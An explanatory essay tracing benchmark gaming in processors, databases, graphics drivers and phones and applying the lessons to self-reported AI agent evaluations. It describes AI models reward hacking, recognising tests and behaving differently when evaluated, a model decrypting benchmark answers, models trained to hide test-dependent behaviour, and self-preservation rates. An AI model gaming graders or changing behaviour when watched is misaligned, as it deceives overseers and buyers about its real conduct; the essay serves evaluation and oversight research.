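# What hardware and database benchmark scandals teach about trusting self-reported AI agent evaluations

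## What a benchmark score claims and why a seller's own score needs checking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare products. Computer buyers have relied on benchmarks for half a century because nobody can judge a processor or a database by looking at it, and manufacturers have usually run the tests themselves. Makers of chips, graphics cards, phones and databases have at times adjusted the product or the test to get a better score. Their industries responded with written test rules, compulsory disclosure, auditors and penalties. Developers of AI agents now often publish their own scores too. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Whether the older remedies would make agent scores more believable depends on what a buyer should be able to learn from a score and on what went wrong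 when nobody checked.

### From a prompt to a score

Engineers call what a benchmark measures the "system under test." For a database, this is the software plus the computer and disks it runs on. For an agent, it is the model plus the agent harness, the software that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and limits.

An invented benchmark has 100 tasks, each to fix a fault in an open-source program. In one task, a calendar program mishandles 29 February. The agent harness sends the model a prompt containing the fault report and gives it a command line and a limit of 50 steps. The model replies with a command to list the program's files, and the harness runs it in a sealed-off copy of the program and returns the output. The model then opens a file, changes two lines, runs the program and gets the same wrong date. It changes a third line and, after 14 steps, replies that the work is finished.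 A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the agent solved the task. In this case, the grader is a program that runs twelve checks hidden from the model. The repaired calendar passes all twelve, so the task counts as solved. The harness also saves the trajectory, the full log of what the agent did in that attempt.

The developer does the same for the other 99 tasks, counts 62 solved in all, and announces a score of 62%. This result is self-reported because the developer tested its own product and published the score. The developer might have allowed 200 steps instead of 50, written hints about common faults into the prompt, or given the agent a second try at the tasks it failed. Each choice could change the score, and a reader who sees only "62%" cannot tell which ones the developer made.

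### Three claims in one number

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit consortium that writes and distributes benchmarks, has carefully set out what anyone who publishes a processor score commits to. According to Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, the computer makers Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun founded it in October 1988 together with the trade paper *E. E. Times*. Vendors at the time quoted speed in millions of instructions per second, although one machine's instruction might do far more work than another's, or they quoted results from test programs so small that they fitted into a processor's fast cache memory and were easy to speed up with compiler tricks. SPEC's first suite, in 1989, had ten programs, several of them real applications such as a compiler and a circuit simulator.

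In the rules for its 2026 processor suites, SPEC treats a published result as an observation of performance, a declaration of expected performance, and a claim about the maturity of the methods behind it.

As an observation, a benchmark result is a record of what happened when a particular system attempted particular tasks. SPEC considers that record meaningful only if the tester also states the test conditions, and it requires a description of every condition that affects performance. For the invented agent, those would include the exact model version, the harness and its prompts, the tools, the step limit, the number of attempts and the grader version. A score of 62% without these details does not meet even this modest standard.

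Whoever publishes a SPEC result also declares that other people can get the same performance, allowing for small variation between runs, using parts they can obtain. The parts must have names that customers recognise, and they must come with documentation, an option for support and the quality that customers expect of a finished product. SPEC gives the example of a compiler that exists only inside the vendor's company under a code name and often generates incorrect code; a result obtained with it would not qualify. An agent developer who scored an unreleased model, or a released model inside a private harness, would have made an observation but could not make this declaration, because customers cannot buy what the developer tested.

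Maturity concerns how the score was obtained. SPEC allows only production-quality methods that work correctly for a larger class of programs than its own benchmarks and that the vendor recommends for such programs. This excludes the "benchmark special", a feature or setting that raises a score without a matching benefit in real use. To meet the same standard, an agent developer would have to show that the prompts, tools and training behind a score also help with work outside the benchmark. Training is harder to check because nobody can switch off one batch of a finished model's training data and test the model again, the way an engineer can switch off a compiler optimisation and time the program again.

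SPEC does allow people to publish processor scores that lack any or all of these qualities if they label them as estimates. Many sound figures for chips still in design are estimates in this sense, and an early score for an unreleased agent could carry the same label.

SPEC also states openly that its rules assume the tester is honest. It employs no independent auditor for these suites, though it encourages review by other members. It also assumes that the tester knows the system better than people with only indirect contact, which is a real argument for letting sellers run the tests. The database industry had three years of seller-run tests with no rules at all, which showed how far sellers could take such an arrangement.

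### Database testing without a referee

The test at the centre of that episode grew out of a purchase by a large retail bank. In 1973 the bank wanted to put 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts online, with a peak load of 100 transactions per second. One bidder asked $5 million and another $25 million, so the bank could compare the bids at $50,000 and $250,000 for each transaction per second. Later versions of the bank's workload circulated under several names. DeWitt and Levine's *Not just correct, but correct and fast* explains that the most common was TP1, which started as an internal code name at IBM.

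By the mid-1980s vendors were advertising their scores on the TP1 benchmark. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes two flaws in these scores. First, vendors fed transactions to the database in a batch, with no network and no users pausing between entries, which left out work the machine would have to do in a real bank. Second, nobody had defined the test closely or supervised its use.

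Jim Gray, a database researcher at Tandem Computers, tried to fix the definition. He and about two dozen contributors wrote a test named DebitCredit, and the trade magazine *Datamation* published a condensed version on April 1, 1985. Gray signed it with a joke name, so it is cited as Anon (1985), *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power*. A DebitCredit transaction reads a message from a teller's terminal, updates the customer's account, adds a line to a history file, updates the records of the teller and the branch, and replies to the terminal. The system had to respond to 95% of transactions in under a second. Each simulated teller entered one transaction every 100 seconds, so 10,000 tellers produced 100 per second, and a vendor who claimed 1,000 per second had to simulate ten times as many tellers, branches and accounts. This scaling rule kept vendors from shrinking the account file until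 the whole test ran in memory. The original file took up a gigabyte, at a time when computers typically had 2 to 4 megabytes of memory. Vendors also had to report what the system would cost over five years.

The paper included results for five unnamed systems, ranging from 1 to 400 transactions per second. Vendors had supplied the figures by testing their own products, and Anon noted that customers rarely matched them. Typical customers reported three to five times the cost and a small fraction of the speed. Gray and his contributors suspected, without alleging cheating, that vendors tuned their test systems perfectly while customers were busy getting theirs to work at all. If so, the figures were accurate records of the vendors' tests but a poor guide to what a buyer could expect.

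Then the vendors began to drop requirements. In August 1988, Steven Caniano, who evaluated databases for AT&T, warned in Datamation that on close inspection no two of the tests could be considered equivalent. (He called them all TP1, as the names were used interchangeably by then.) He gave readers a worksheet of questions for vendors. It covered whether the vendor had shrunk the database, perhaps far enough to fit in memory, whether the system kept the duplicate log that protects a bank's records after a crash, and whether the tested product was on sale or existed only for benchmarking. He also had readers ask whether the vendor counted transactions that the system rejected, for instance when two of them blocked each other. A rejected transaction does no work, so if rejections counted, the system that failed most often would score best.

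A dispute between Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and IBM shows how little a benchmark score could settle without agreed rules. DEC published tests in which two IBM machines managed 5.0 and 7.3 transactions per second. A consultant hired by IBM got 17.1 and 22.1 from the same models. DEC objected that IBM had simulated only 10 terminals for each transaction per second, where DEC had simulated 100. IBM reran the tests with DEC's ratio and got 15.8 and 20.8. This is IBM's account, given by one of its managers at a seminar covered by Tech Monitor. If the figures are right, changing the number of terminals lowered IBM's results by less than a tenth, and they were still about three times DEC's. DEC's tests had passed an external audit, but that did not end the dispute, because the auditor had no agreed rules to check them against and DEC had not yet published its promised report on its method.

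Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, had already been campaigning for common rules. He and the consultant Tom Sawyer sent some 50 vendors a proposal that would give a test 70 points for meeting the mandatory requirements and 100 for also meeting the optional ones. On August 10, 1988, eight companies agreed to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The count of eight is the TPC's own; a Tech Monitor report on the founding lists seven, including DEC, Tandem, Sybase and Wang. IBM joined soon after.

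The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in November 1989. In some respects, TPC-A was less demanding than Gray's DebitCredit. It required 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds instead of 95% within one, and 10 terminals per transaction per second instead of 100. But all vendors now had to meet the same requirements instead of choosing which parts of the test to run. They also had to publish the test data in a full disclosure report, a public document describing how they obtained the result.

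### From databases to agents

It is tempting to move straight from this history to a recommendation for AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The seller of a product runs the test and gains from a good score.
2. Buyers see the score but cannot see the run.
3. Sellers in that position have tuned their products to tests, or trimmed the tests.
4. Written rules, disclosure and audit reduced the practice.
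5. Agent developers are in a similar position.
6. So the same institutions would make agent scores more credible.

Sellers almost certainly trimmed tests between 1985 and 1988 when nobody stopped them. Licence terms also kept buyers uninformed. After an academic benchmark made some products look bad in 1983, every major database vendor except IBM added a licence clause against publishing benchmark results. As DeWitt and Levine point out, results then had to come from the vendors.

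It is harder to judge how much the new institutions achieved. Shanley, writing for the TPC, credits its auditors, who became compulsory in 1993, with stopping most bad results before publication. He also grants that the best TPC-A score rose too steeply, from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second, to reflect real-world gains alone, and that vendors had partly learned from one another how to run the test. In *TPC-C*, an account of a later TPC benchmark, Raab concedes that engineers came to optimise for the benchmark rather than for general use. Twenty years after the TPC was founded, DeWitt and Levine still thought that customers essentially never reproduced vendors' numbers. All of these writers were insiders, and none could compare their industry with one that had no such rules or audits. The rules and audits probably made scores comparable for the first time, but did much less to make them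 predict the performance a customer would get.

Like the database vendors of 1985, agent developers control how their own product is tested. They can choose the harness, the limits and the number of attempts, and a good score helps sell the product. For a safety claim, the convenient score may be a low one, for example on a test of how well an agent breaks into computers. Buyers of agents are better off in one way, because anyone with access to the model and a public benchmark can rerun the test. They can't do this with unreleased models or private tests.

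The comparison with hardware and databases looks weakest on repeatability. A chip or a numbered release of a database stays the same from day to day, and SPEC can handle the remaining variation by having testers run each program three times and take the median, or twice and take the slower run. An agent may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with nothing changed. If the agent in the invented example had a 62% chance of solving every task, its score out of 100 would typically vary by about five points between runs by chance. It would vary less if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved others. If two agents scored three points apart on a single run each, their order might well reverse on the next run.

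Many agents are also offered as online services, and the developer can replace the model or rewrite the harness without changing the product's name. A full disclosure report would then accurately describe a system that no longer exists. SPEC's requirement that buyers can obtain the tested parts depends on those parts staying the same.

The biggest problem with the analogy is that an agent can find shortcuts by itself. When a database vendor left out the duplicate log, an engineer had made that decision, and a rule could forbid it. In the calendar task, the agent might come across the hidden checks and write code that returns the twelve expected dates without repairing anything. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a task marked as solved without showing the skill being tested. The closest database example is Caniano's case of rejected transactions, where a careless count rewarded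 a system for failing, but a reader of the rules could spot that fault before anyone ran the test. An agent's developer may not know that the agent took a shortcut, and could publish an inflated score in good faith. An auditor who checked the settings and the arithmetic but never opened the trajectories would approve it.

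## Products that recognise the test, and models that do

Database vendors in the 1980s ran their own tests, so they could leave out the parts that slowed their products down. Graphics card manufacturers could not do this with the most popular test of their cards, because magazines and customers ran it themselves. But the manufacturers could write software that recognised the test and behaved differently while it ran, so a reviewer who followed every instruction could still publish a misleading score.

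### Eight detectors in one graphics driver

The test was 3DMark03, a Futuremark program that draws game-like scenes and scores a PC on how fast it draws them. The graphics card's driver, software from the card's maker, translates the program's drawing commands into instructions for the card. In the public version of 3DMark03, the camera always follows the same path, but a developer's version lets users move it freely. In 2003, some of Futuremark's industry partners used the developer's version on PCs with Nvidia cards. When they moved the camera off its usual path, parts of the scenes looked wrong.

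Futuremark's *Audit Report* of 23 May 2003 describes eight mechanisms in Nvidia's drivers that recognised some part of 3DMark03. Most then reduced the card's work. In the fourth scene, the driver recognised the sky's shader (a small program that works out the position or colour of what appears on screen). It then added two clipping planes, invisible walls beyond which the card draws nothing, just outside the default camera's view. The card skipped part of the sky, but the public test looked normal. A tester with the free camera could turn and see the sky end abruptly.

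The driver apparently also replaced Futuremark's shader for the water in that scene with one of Nvidia's own. The water looked similar but not identical, and on some systems the frame rate early in the scene more than doubled. In the second scene, set around a spaceship, the driver saved time by not wiping the old picture from memory before drawing the next one. Leftovers from the old picture would have smeared the stars, so the driver did wipe the memory whenever the default camera showed outer space, which means its programmers must have known exactly when that would happen.

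These detectors were easy to defeat. In most cases, Futuremark could stop the driver from recognising a shader with a change as small as swapping two registers, the numbered slots where the shader keeps its intermediate values. The swap does not affect the shader's result as long as it is made consistently.

Futuremark put such changes into a new build of 3DMark03. An Nvidia GeForceFX 5900 Ultra scored 5,806 points on the old build and 4,679 on the new one. The audit calls this a 24.1% drop, but the score fell by 19.4% (1,127 ÷ 5,806 = 0.194). The 24.1% is how much higher the old score was than the new one (5,806 ÷ 4,679 = 1.241). Both figures are far above Futuremark's 3% margin of error. Futuremark called the mechanisms cheats but later retracted the word.

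A card from Nvidia's rival ATI lost 1.9% on the new build. That was inside the margin of error, so ATI would have passed if Futuremark had looked only at the total. But almost all the loss came from the fourth scene, where the result changed by 8.2%. According to The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03*, ATI then confirmed that its driver rearranged the water and sky shaders, and promised to remove the changes.

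### A phone that ran faster for benchmarks

In 2018, reviewers at the website AnandTech noticed that the Honor Play, a phone from Huawei's sub-brand Honor, scored oddly low in some tests compared with other phones built on the same chip. Frumusanu and Cutress (2018), in *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour*, traced this to the custom versions of the benchmarks that developers had given them, which the phone did not recognise. In one graphics test, the phone rendered 127.36 frames per second at 8.57 watts when it recognised the benchmark, and 66.54 frames per second at 4.39 watts when it did not.

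Frumusanu (2018), in *UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks*, explained that Huawei's new software limited the phone to about 4 to 4.5 watts in demanding 3D work but exempted a list of named benchmarks. The chip could run at the higher speed shown in those benchmarks, but the phone's owner could not get that speed in a game, because the game was not on the list.

UL, a safety-testing company that had bought Futuremark, then checked three Huawei models in its own laboratory. It ran the public version of 3DMark from the app store and a private version that no manufacturer had seen. Both versions contained the same tests, but scores were up to 47% higher on the public one (UL, 2018). UL removed the three models from its rankings, along with a fourth that AnandTech had tested.

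Wang Chenglu, head of software in Huawei's consumer business, told Frumusanu and Cutress that other manufacturers got high scores by the same means and that Huawei "cannot stay silent". He also doubted that a single benchmark number could represent what a user experiences. A company statement quoted by Android Authority (2018) described the detection as a feature, saying that the software recognises a benchmarking application and "intelligently adapts" to a "Performance Mode". In a joint statement with UL (2018), Huawei also said that the phones used artificial intelligence to give each situation the resources it needed.

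UL's measurements count against that last explanation. Both versions of 3DMark demanded the same work, so software that responded to the amount of work would have treated them alike. Huawei agreed to let users switch on the fast mode themselves, which UL's rules allow as long as the mode is off by default.

AnandTech caught Samsung doing something similar in 2013, and the practice continues. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (April 2026) reported scores up to 24% higher on the public app than on a renamed private copy. The maker told Android Authority that users should decide how to balance power and heat. But UL had found no way to turn off the fast mode while 3DMark was running, and had measured surface temperatures above 50°C.

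### What the paired test assumes

Futuremark and UL both compared a version of the test the product could recognise with a disguised version it could not. A better result on the recognisable version is due to recognition if both versions require the same work, the product really cannot recognise the disguised one, and the gap is larger than the normal variation between runs.

UL could be confident that the work was equal because it had not changed the test itself. Futuremark had altered shaders, so it had to make sure the changes affected neither the picture nor the speed. Other makers' cards provided an independent check, since a harder test would have slowed them too.

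The disguised version must be kept secret to stay unrecognisable, so a published disguise may not last. When Futuremark released its new build, it warned that future drivers might detect that one too. A product that recognised both versions would inflate both scores, and the gap between them would disappear. A large gap is therefore strong evidence of detection, but the lack of a gap is much weaker evidence that a product isn't detecting the test.

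### Agents can recognise more than a name

Huawei's phones recognised benchmarks by the app's name, so renaming the app was enough to avoid detection. Any part of an agent's task may suggest a test, including the wording of the request and the contents of the files. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and this may change how the model behaves.

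*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models recognise tests, using 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed records to twelve models and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Different questions worked best for different models, so they used a fifth of the data to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Each record's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test.

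The main result is each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest one did best. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so 0.89 is probably no longer the top of the range. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models' evaluation awareness had risen in a few months from almost nothing to near the American level.

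The AUROC figures warrant caution because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can sort records on request may never consider the question while it works. The researchers therefore treat their figures as an upper bound, which holds only if the models answered honestly. The real-use records also came from public sources and may differ from a company's ordinary traffic. Style affected the scores too. All the models in one comparison rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

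The answers also depended on what the researchers asked. GPT-5.4 classed about nine in ten or more records from a software-repair benchmark as tests when asked about their origin, but almost none when asked about the motivation behind them. Unlike a driver, which either matches a shader or doesn't, a model can apparently treat a task as a benchmark item and as useful work at the same time.

It may be impossible to make some tests look like real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably do not yet do. A model that roughly knows where people use it could reasonably suspect a test from the job alone. Ordinary capability tests should be easier to disguise, since people do ask agents to repair programs, but a model may still recognise a famous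 benchmark. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Equal work and larger noise

It is also hard to give an agent the same work twice, once as a test and once as real use. The closest attempt so far is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six models studied succeeded less often in the tests, whereas in the Nvidia and Huawei cases recognising the test always raised the score.

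Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is less exact than UL's, however. UL could run the same test under another name, whereas Hsu and Arnesen had to match test situations with real ones that called for a similar decision. If the test situations were a little harder, the added difficulty would explain some of the gap.

Chance variation is also a bigger problem with agents. Suppose the invented agent from the previous section attempts 100 tasks in a recognisable version and 100 in a disguised one, with a 62% chance of solving any task in either. Its two scores would typically differ by about seven points by chance alone, and a tester would need a gap of about 13 points for the usual 95% confidence. If recognition inflated the agent's score as much as it did Nvidia's, a score of 50% would become 62%, and that 12-point gap would fall just short of the threshold. To establish a gap of two points, the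 tester would need roughly 4,500 attempts at each version. A single run of each version is therefore seldom enough for an agent, though it is often enough for a phone.

### Raising and lowering awareness

Researchers who have a model's weights can avoid having to match tasks. They keep the task the same and change the model's awareness.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied test awareness in three open models. They collected passages in which a model's written reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and trained a simple classifier to find the internal activity that accompanied them. They then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken that activity. In QwQ-32B, weakening it cut the share of answers that mentioned testing from 17.7% to 0.8%, and strengthening it raised the share to 57.9%.

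The researchers then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as forging a student's transcript with a software tool. One request in each pair named a real university and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model used the tool when the university was real.

| Model | Unedited | Awareness lowered | Awareness raised |
|---|---|---|---|
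| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.3% | 27.5% |

Only Qwen3 fits the common worry that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. When the researchers lowered its awareness of being tested, it carried out twice as many harmful requests. The other two models carried out more harmful requests when their awareness was higher, possibly because a test request seems to hurt nobody. All three unedited models also complied much more often when the requests named invented universities, which fits that explanation. QwQ complied with 69.7% of those requests. Testing only with names like "Test University" would have made these models look more dangerous than they were with realistic requests.

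These figures are not conclusive. On two other sets of prompts, where a grader model judged whether the answer complied, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance after the same kind of editing. Editing the weights may also change more than the model's awareness of being tested.

Later experiments have not settled which way the effect goes. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its measured rate of self-preservation nearly unchanged, while raising awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. There may have been little to suppress, since words that suggest awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unedited model's answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted statements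 about being tested into open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers.

Some of this disagreement may arise because "this is a test" doesn't specify what the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told agents only that they were being evaluated. When they also stated an objective, the success rate changed substantially, in opposite directions for correct and wrong objectives. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a request was a test of ability than when it reasoned that the request was a test of safety.

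A small experiment with a current model fits this explanation. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The figures for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The comparison rests on one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the task stayed the same and the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. The added line also hinted at an objective by mentioning behaviour, which could be why it worked when Hsu and Arnesen's bare announcement did not.

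A tester therefore cannot correct an agent's score by subtracting a standard amount for awareness, because nobody can say in advance whether awareness raised or lowered it. Published safety reports don't yet provide this information. In 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

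### A detector that nobody wrote

Nvidia's clipping planes made sense only if somebody had studied the camera's path and chosen where to put them. Huawei's list contained the names of particular benchmarks. In both cases, the product contained evidence that a person had decided to treat the test differently.

A model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the open Olmo models at successive stages of training. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, already represented test questions and ordinary chat differently. The difference became clearer when the developers trained the models on example answers, then stayed about the same in later stages. The test questions included school mathematics, so part of the measured difference may come from how exam questions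 look.

It makes little sense to accuse a developer of writing a cheat if it has merely trained a model on a lot of text, but the developer is still responsible for what it says about the scores. If it knows that its agent behaves differently in tests and still presents a test score as a forecast of real use, it is making, without grounds, what SPEC calls a declaration of expected performance.

A dishonest developer could also deliberately train a model to behave differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add a certain kind of annotation to their programs more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7.0% remained in one model and 65.3% in another. Such a model has no line of code that names a benchmark,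 so an outsider who found the gap would need the training data or the company's internal records to tell whether the developer had intended it.

Reading a model's reasoning for mentions of a test is not a reliable substitute. Heidari and colleagues found that at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and that the mentions barely matched what they measured inside the model. Counting spontaneous mentions can also wrongly suggest that awareness has fallen between releases. According to UK AI Security Institute figures quoted by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified only 12.5% of tests, while Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

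Donnelly and colleagues tested whether tools that inspect a model's internal activity could do better. They trained a version of the model Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping the subject out of its reasoning. They used the sign to identify which prompts the model had recognised, then checked three families of tools against it. None could reliably predict the sign, although the model relied on fairly obvious clues. It printed § on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but on only 1.1% of the tasks in a test of harmful agents.

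Models are also harder to repair than products. ATI could delete its altered shaders, and Huawei could put its fast mode in a menu. No developer has shown that it can remove evaluation awareness from a model without changing anything else, and the three models that Abdelnabi and Salem edited did not all change in the same direction. Outsiders can't try such edits on a model whose weights are secret. They can compare tests with real use only if they have records of real use, and for commercial agents the developer holds most of those. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is useful, but the result is another self-reported score.

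## Legitimate optimisation and tuning made only for the benchmark

Nvidia's driver and Huawei's phones changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, so a disguised copy of the test exposed them. Vendors can also tune a product in ways that are always active. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, might rearrange a certain kind of loop wherever it finds one. Renaming the benchmark would not change the score, and customers' programs that contain similar loops would also run faster. Some of this tuning helps nearly everyone and some helps only a single program, so benchmark organisations have had to decide how broadly an optimisation must help to count as legitimate.

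### One program out of ten

SPEC's 1989 processor suite ran into trouble with an optimisation whose usefulness nobody disputed. One of its ten programs, matrix300, did arithmetic on matrices (grids of numbers) too large for a processor's cache, so the processor kept fetching the same numbers from slower main memory. KAP, a tool from Kuck & Associates that rewrote Fortran programs before compilation, used a technique called cache blocking. It reordered the work into small blocks so that the processor could reuse each block while it was still in the cache. Case (1992), in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, reported that this technique could improve the matrix300 result by a factor of five or more, and considered it legitimate and beneficial in many settings.

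Speeding up one program distorted the overall score. For each of the ten programs, SPEC divided the time an old reference computer had needed by the time the tested machine needed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the tenth root of their product. If matrix300 ran five times faster and nothing else changed, the score grew by a factor of 5^(1/10), or about 1.17. The machine would look 17% faster, but a buyer who worked with large matrices could expect a much larger gain, and a buyer who compiled software could expect none.

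Another weakness of Matrix300 was that its input numbers were written into its source code, so an aggressive compiler could work out much of the answer in advance and delete most of the calculation. Real users rarely run a program whose data never change.

SPEC left cache blocking legal but changed the test. It dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suites, had the remaining programs read their data from files, and increased the number of floating-point programs (those that calculate with fractions) from six to fourteen. A fivefold gain on one program raises a six-program average by 31% but a fourteen-program average by only 12%. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the new floating-point suite than on the 1989 one. Losing a fivefold gain on matrix300 would explain a fall of about 24%, so either IBM's gain had been much larger or the machine also did worse on the new programs for other reasons.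 Many vendors kept quoting their 1989 scores, which were usually higher.

For its 1995 suite, SPEC asked vendors to try to break the candidate programs and threw out any they broke. Its president, Kaivalya Dixit, told Computer Business Review that benchmarks had to change every two years or vendors would learn to manipulate them.

Agent benchmarks usually report the share of tasks solved, which limits the weight of any one task. In the invented benchmark of 100 repairs, a trick for a single task adds one point at most. But many of a benchmark's tasks often come from the same few programs. If 30 of the 100 faults were in the calendar program, a developer who taught an agent that program's layout could gain up to 30 points, and customers with other programs would see no improvement.

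### Stored answers to known questions

The TPC had a harder time with TPC-D, which it approved in 1994 for databases that answer managers' questions about large collections of business data. The TPC meant the test's 17 read-only queries to represent ad hoc use, in which people ask whatever occurs to them and nobody can prepare the database for the question.

Vendors then introduced materialised views, which store full or partial answers to queries that an administrator expects. Suppose a retailer's managers often ask for total sales by region and month. The database would normally read millions of sales records and add them up for every query. With a materialised view, it adds them up when it loads the data and stores the totals. When a manager sends the usual query, the database finds those totals and reads them instead of the sales records.

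Vendors knew TPC-D's queries in advance, so they knew which totals to store. In March 1999, Shanley's *TPC Benchmark Status* reported that the times for several queries had fallen nearly to zero because the database now did much of the work while loading the data. Council members who discussed the technology agreed that it benefited customers, and Shanley partly credited TPC-D with bringing it to market.

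ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) quoted a Microsoft product manager who said that materialized views cut work from hours to seconds, though they required extra processing elsewhere in the database. The analyst Mike Schiff explained that the views greatly helped people who knew their queries in advance, but not people who guessed wrong or constantly asked new questions. TPC-D was meant to represent people who constantly asked new questions, so a valuable feature had made its scores misleading.

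The vendors' motives don't settle whether the feature was legitimate. Serge Rielau, a developer of IBM's DB2 database, wrote in a comment on the Software Memories post *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009) that IBM and Oracle had raced to release materialised views first, partly to beat each other's TPC-D scores, and had made the benchmark obsolete within months. He conceded that executives had paid for all the features in a later DB2 release to win another TPC benchmark, but said the developers had used the money for features they believed would improve the product. If his account is right, a rule against anything built to win a benchmark would have banned useful work.

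In April 1999 the TPC replaced TPC-D with two tests. TPC-R, for routine business reports, allowed stored answers, and TPC-H, for ad hoc questions, did not. This distinction was hard to put into words, and by June the council had to tighten the wording of TPC-H because it still seemed to permit structures that went against the test's purpose, according to Shanley's July 1999 *TPC Benchmark Status*. *The Making of TPC-DS* (Nambiar and Poess, 2006) pointed out that engineers could also still tune their software for TPC-H's few known queries. It recorded that TPC-R never attracted notable attention and that the TPC retired it in January 2006.

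Shanley defended comparisons among the old TPC-D results by arguing that every vendor could have used the new technology under the same rules. Equal access made the contest fair to vendors, but it did not help a buyer who expected to run unpredictable queries.

An agent developer could do something similar by having the agent harness read the calendar program before the benchmark starts and store notes on how it works. These notes would help a customer who keeps an agent on one program for months. But someone who brings a new program every day would have to wait while the harness wrote them, so a score that left out the preparation time would be too optimistic for that customer.

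### Oracle's discrete transactions

In 1992 Oracle announced version 7 of its database, along with much better results on TPC-A, a bank test, and on TPC-B, a version of that test without terminals or a network. On one DEC computer, the TPC-B score rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second. In *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992), Charles Levine of Tandem, a competitor, pointed out that the tests had used a new option. He did not attribute the whole increase to this option, since Oracle had probably made general improvements and the testers had changed how the database looked up accounts.

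Oracle's database normally saves the old value of anything a transaction changes, so that a long-running query can read the data as they stood when it began. A discrete transaction keeps its changes in memory until it is ready to finish, then applies them all at once and saves no old values. This is faster, but a discrete transaction can't read its own changes, alter the same block of stored data twice, or span several databases. A long query also fails if it needs a record that a discrete transaction has changed since the query began.

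The TPC's bank transaction was short enough to fit these limits, but it had to report the customer's new balance after updating the account, and a discrete transaction could not look that up in the ordinary way. The testers worked around this with a trigger, a small program that the database runs automatically when a record changes.

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the discrete transactions option solely to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, Standish argued that discrete transactions bypassed many of the database's integrity features, kept only those needed for TPC-A, and would suit very few real applications, if any. Oracle replied that it had kept to the letter of the rules, which did not mention benchmark specials, and that the option served customers who specialised in transaction processing. It also sued Standish for defamation.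 Tech Monitor reported a rumour that Tandem was backing Standish financially, but the technical criticism does not depend on Standish's impartiality, because Oracle's own manual set out the main restrictions.

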